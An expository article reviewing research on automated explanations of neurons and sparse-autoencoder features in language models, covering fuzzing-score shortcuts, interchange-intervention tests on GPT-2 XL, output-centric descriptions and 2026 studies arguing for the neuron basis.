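Fuzzing data can also reveal the answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of the model GPT-2 small. The runs are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations. The excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts the activating ones around the feature's strongest activation, which therefore falls on the middle token in 91.3 percent of them. The software marks the middle token in activating excerpts but almost never in the others.

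A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating excerpts) of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. Counting the marks scored nearly as high as the rule, at 0.969, because non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed their positions from the software's code. If the marks in non-activating excerpts were in random places, the middle-token rule would reach only 0.880. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks are.

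It is less clear whether the language models used any of this. Across 50 of the features, Chen found 16 excerpts per model in which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and each of three models got at least 14 of them right. This suggests they were not relying on the middle token, though 16 excerpts are very few. The models tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, so they may have used the number of marks.

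Chen proposes cutting excerpts at random points, so that the peak activation can fall anywhere, and marking non-activating excerpts in the same pattern as activating ones. The second change has not been tested. Chen tested the first by simulation on 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 when Chen shuffled them among the features, so the explanations still helped when the position of the peak was no longer a clue.

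## Does changing the neurons change what the model does?

To find out whether GPT-2 XL uses the information in a neuron, Huang and colleagues copy the neuron's activation from one run of the model into another, which they call an interchange intervention. Suppose a neuron has the explanation "years". The test then has three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
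2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Read the next token. Without the swap, it would be "2024". If it is now "2001", the swap succeeded. If it is still "2024", or anything else, the swap failed.

Call the sentence that the model is completing the base, b, and the sentence that supplies the activation the source, s. An explanation of neuron a passes if, for every pair of base and source:

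τ(M[a ← a(s)](b)) = τ(M(s))

M(s) is an ordinary run of the model on the source. M[a ← a(s)](b) is a run on the base with the neuron set to the value it has on the source, and τ picks out the answer. With that one value changed, the model should give the same answer on the base as it does on the source.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that satisfy this equation. Researchers can also swap many neurons at once. For IIA@K, they rank the neurons in a set, such as a layer, by how confidently a method assigns the explanation to each, then swap the top K percent. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so K = 1 means swapping 64 of them.

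### The tasks

The sentence about years only illustrates the method. For the test, the team chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27 percent of OpenAI's collection, and wrote two tasks for each concept. The last column gives each concept's share as an average number of neurons per layer.

| Concept | Tasks | Share of explanations | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
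| Numbers | unit conversion; numerical comparison | 13% | 832 |
| Verbs | verb tense; transitive or intransitive | 9% | 576 |
| Locations | capital of a country; city of a landmark | 4% | 256 |
| Names of people | gender agreement; position held | 1% | 64 |
| Time expressions | verb tense; next day | 0.3% | 19 |
| Plural inflection | subject-verb agreement; noun-pronoun agreement | 0.1% | 6 |

In the capitals task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If the team swaps in activations from the same prompt about France, the answer should become "Paris". Each task has at least 30 such prompts, which the team paired at random to make 256 pairs. The team first checked that the model completes the prompts correctly, so that a failed swap could not just mean the model was bad at the task.

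In layers 1 to 24, the team swapped activations at the tokens that express the concept. In later layers, it swapped them at the last token, where the model predicts the next one.

The team compared three ways of choosing the neurons. One ranks them by explanation score and another picks them at random. The third favors neurons that fire strongly on the concept's tokens in the test sentences and weakly on the other tokens.

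### The results

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. For numbers, the explanations beat random choice but still fell far short of ranking neurons by activation. Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations offer little or no advantage over random choice for deciding which neurons to edit.

Swapping all of the neurons had an effect on every task, and accuracy rose as the team swapped more of them. However, the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior. The effect was strongest in the first layer, where the top 20 percent of neurons by activation (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80 percent of it. Middle and later layers affected the answer only when the team swapped several consecutive layers together.

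The ranking by activation did well even though it uses no interventions, only a record of which tokens each neuron fires on. Knowing what a neuron fires on therefore helps a lot in finding neurons that the model uses. This suggests that GPT-4's explanations failed the second test partly because they were inaccurate about what neurons fire on. Huang's team was not surprised by the result, given the low precision and recall they had already found.

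### How far the results go

The ranking by activation had an advantage because it selected neurons using the test sentences. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from general text, without information about the tasks. The gap between the two rankings therefore overstates how much better an explanation could reasonably have done. The comparison with random neurons doesn't have this problem.

Some concepts have very few explanations. Only about six neurons per layer have an explanation about plurals, so at K = 1 roughly nine in ten of the 64 swapped neurons would have explanations about something else. Such a ranking can hardly differ from a random one. Numbers have the most explanations and are the only concept for which the explanations helped. But a shortage of explanations can't account for the result for verbs, which have nearly 600 neurons per layer and did no better than random.

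OpenAI had also given low scores to many of the explanations in this test. Only about 1,700 neurons have explanations that scored at least 0.8, which is about 35 per layer across all concepts, so even the smallest selection of 64 has to include weaker ones. The result shows that OpenAI's collection as a whole is a poor guide to which neurons to change, but it doesn't show that this is true of the best explanations.

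A failed swap also doesn't prove that the model ignores a neuron. If 100 neurons carry the year and a researcher changes one, the other 99 still carry 2023, and the model will probably still answer "2024". This could happen even if each of the 100 contributes to the answer and has a correct explanation. Swapping a larger group reduces this problem, but only if the group includes most of the neurons that carry the concept.

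This matters to anyone who wants to use the explanations for editing or safety checks, but it doesn't count against OpenAI's claims, which did not cover downstream effects.

### OpenAI's own causal score

OpenAI also had a causal test, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as the "gold standard" of OpenAI's two scoring methods. The test replaces a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 predicts from the explanation, then compares the resulting change in the model's output with the change from fixing the neuron at its average value. An explanation gets a high score if the predicted activations preserve the output much better than the average does.

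Bills and colleagues found that ablation scores tended to rise with correlation scores. This can be consistent with Huang's results because the two tests measure different things. Ablation scoring measures whether an explanation predicts activations well enough to replace the real ones. The score is relative to the neuron's own effect, so even a neuron with very little influence can score well. The explanation also doesn't have to describe that effect. For example, "periods" could get a perfect ablation score whether the neuron helps the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. The interchange test measures whether the neurons carry the concept strongly enough to change the model's answer.

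### Describing what a neuron does to the output

If explanations based on inputs are poor guides to effects, researchers can try describing the effects directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the 2023 tests, compared the two approaches in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They studied sparse autoencoder features in three models and 2,560 neurons in a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

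One of the team's features fires mainly on text about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model produce more words related to war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The team used two methods to find what a unit promotes. VocabProj multiplies the unit's output direction by the matrix that converts the model's final numbers into token scores, showing which tokens the unit promotes. TokenChange amplifies the unit while the model processes 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. For both methods, GPT-4o mini then writes a description based on the resulting list of tokens.

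To test a description, the team had the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four levels of amplification, which gave 12 texts. The team made two more sets of 12 by amplifying two random features, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

For features in the main stream of numbers that passes between layers in Google's Gemma 2, descriptions based on activating text picked out the right set about 49 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for VocabProj and 55 percent for TokenChange. Descriptions based on activating text better predicted what makes a unit fire, and combining the approaches generally worked best on both tests. For units in MLP layers, the best methods reached only 45 to 50 percent. The team suggests that these units may be harder to steer because MLP layers change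 the model's numbers gradually.

The descriptions often differed in substance. The team read 100 pairs in which both descriptions had passed both tests, and 41 of the pairs were similar. In 23 pairs, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. In another 23, the description based on outputs was more general, and in the other 13, the two had no clear relation.

Paulo and colleagues measure effects with what they call intervention scoring. A model writes some text normally and some while the researchers amplify a feature. A second model then reads each text and gives a probability to the feature's description, z:

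S = average of log p(z | text with the intervention) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

The score is high if the intervention makes the description much easier to guess. A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to describe, so the team compares only interventions that change the output probabilities by the same amount.

They tested features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B and found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores. Each feature had two descriptions, one written from activating texts and the other from the effects of interventions. The correlation therefore suggests that some features that are hard to describe by their inputs are easier to describe by their effects, not that accurate descriptions of inputs are bad descriptions of outputs. For example, one feature makes the model write words about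 reputation but fires on text with no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

Gur-Arieh's team holds a feature at a high value on every token. This is a good way to learn how to steer a model, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength. Huang's team swaps in only values that the neurons had on another sentence, so its tests are closer to the model's normal operation.

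### Single neurons or groups?

Huang and colleagues blame the choice to study single neurons as well as the explanations. A model may spread a concept over many neurons, and each neuron may take part in several concepts, so it isn't always possible to isolate what one neuron does. They think the rise in accuracy with larger groups of neurons supports this view. They recommend explaining how groups of neurons act together, and looking beyond the MLP layers to attention and to the numbers that pass between layers.

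Many researchers moved in this direction by training sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

Zhengxuan Wu, another co-author of the 2023 tests, was among them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used the model's gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to the choice and kept those that contributed most. To check the selection, they set all the other MLP neurons to their average activations, and about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely. When they set the selected neurons to their averages instead, the preference almost disappeared.

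They also found a single neuron with a clear effect. They gave a version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. On most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron's automated description, *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*, is a good hint about this effect but describes only the neuron's input.

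Huang's team had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL. The results probably differ partly because Arora and colleagues searched for neurons by their estimated effects, while Huang's team used explanations and activations. The models also differ. Llama's MLP layers have gates, an extra set of multiplications that GPT-2 XL lacks, and Arora's team thinks gating may let a model store more concepts while keeping few neurons active.

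The broadest defense of neurons comes from Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's explanation project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He argues that seemingly unrelated concepts often share a history. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

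The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits, not from changing neurons, so it does not answer Huang's second test. Cammarata also notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) do test causal effects in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of its neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. In a test similar to OpenAI's ablation scoring, they switched off a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. The simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is good evidence that descriptions can capture the activations that matter most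 to the model's predictions, but the test, like ablation scoring, doesn't show whether the descriptions explain what a neuron does to the output.

The error figure also comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number kept rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, explaining a single prediction may take more work as models grow.

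Working in Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested causal effects by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both in the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and as the name of a Gospel's author. Its inputs seem to come from two unrelated subjects, but its output is the same for both. Its automated description, which is based on inputs, doesn't mention "John".

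In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, which agrees with Huang's finding that behavior depends on groups of neurons. The neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still interpret the group one neuron at a time.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried picking neurons to change, a task for which GPT-4's explanations had been little better than chance. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the texts that activate them most, their automated descriptions and a readout of what they add to the output. Changing these neurons steered the models about as well as methods that require training. Because the selection combined all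 three kinds of information, the result doesn't show how well the descriptions would have worked alone.
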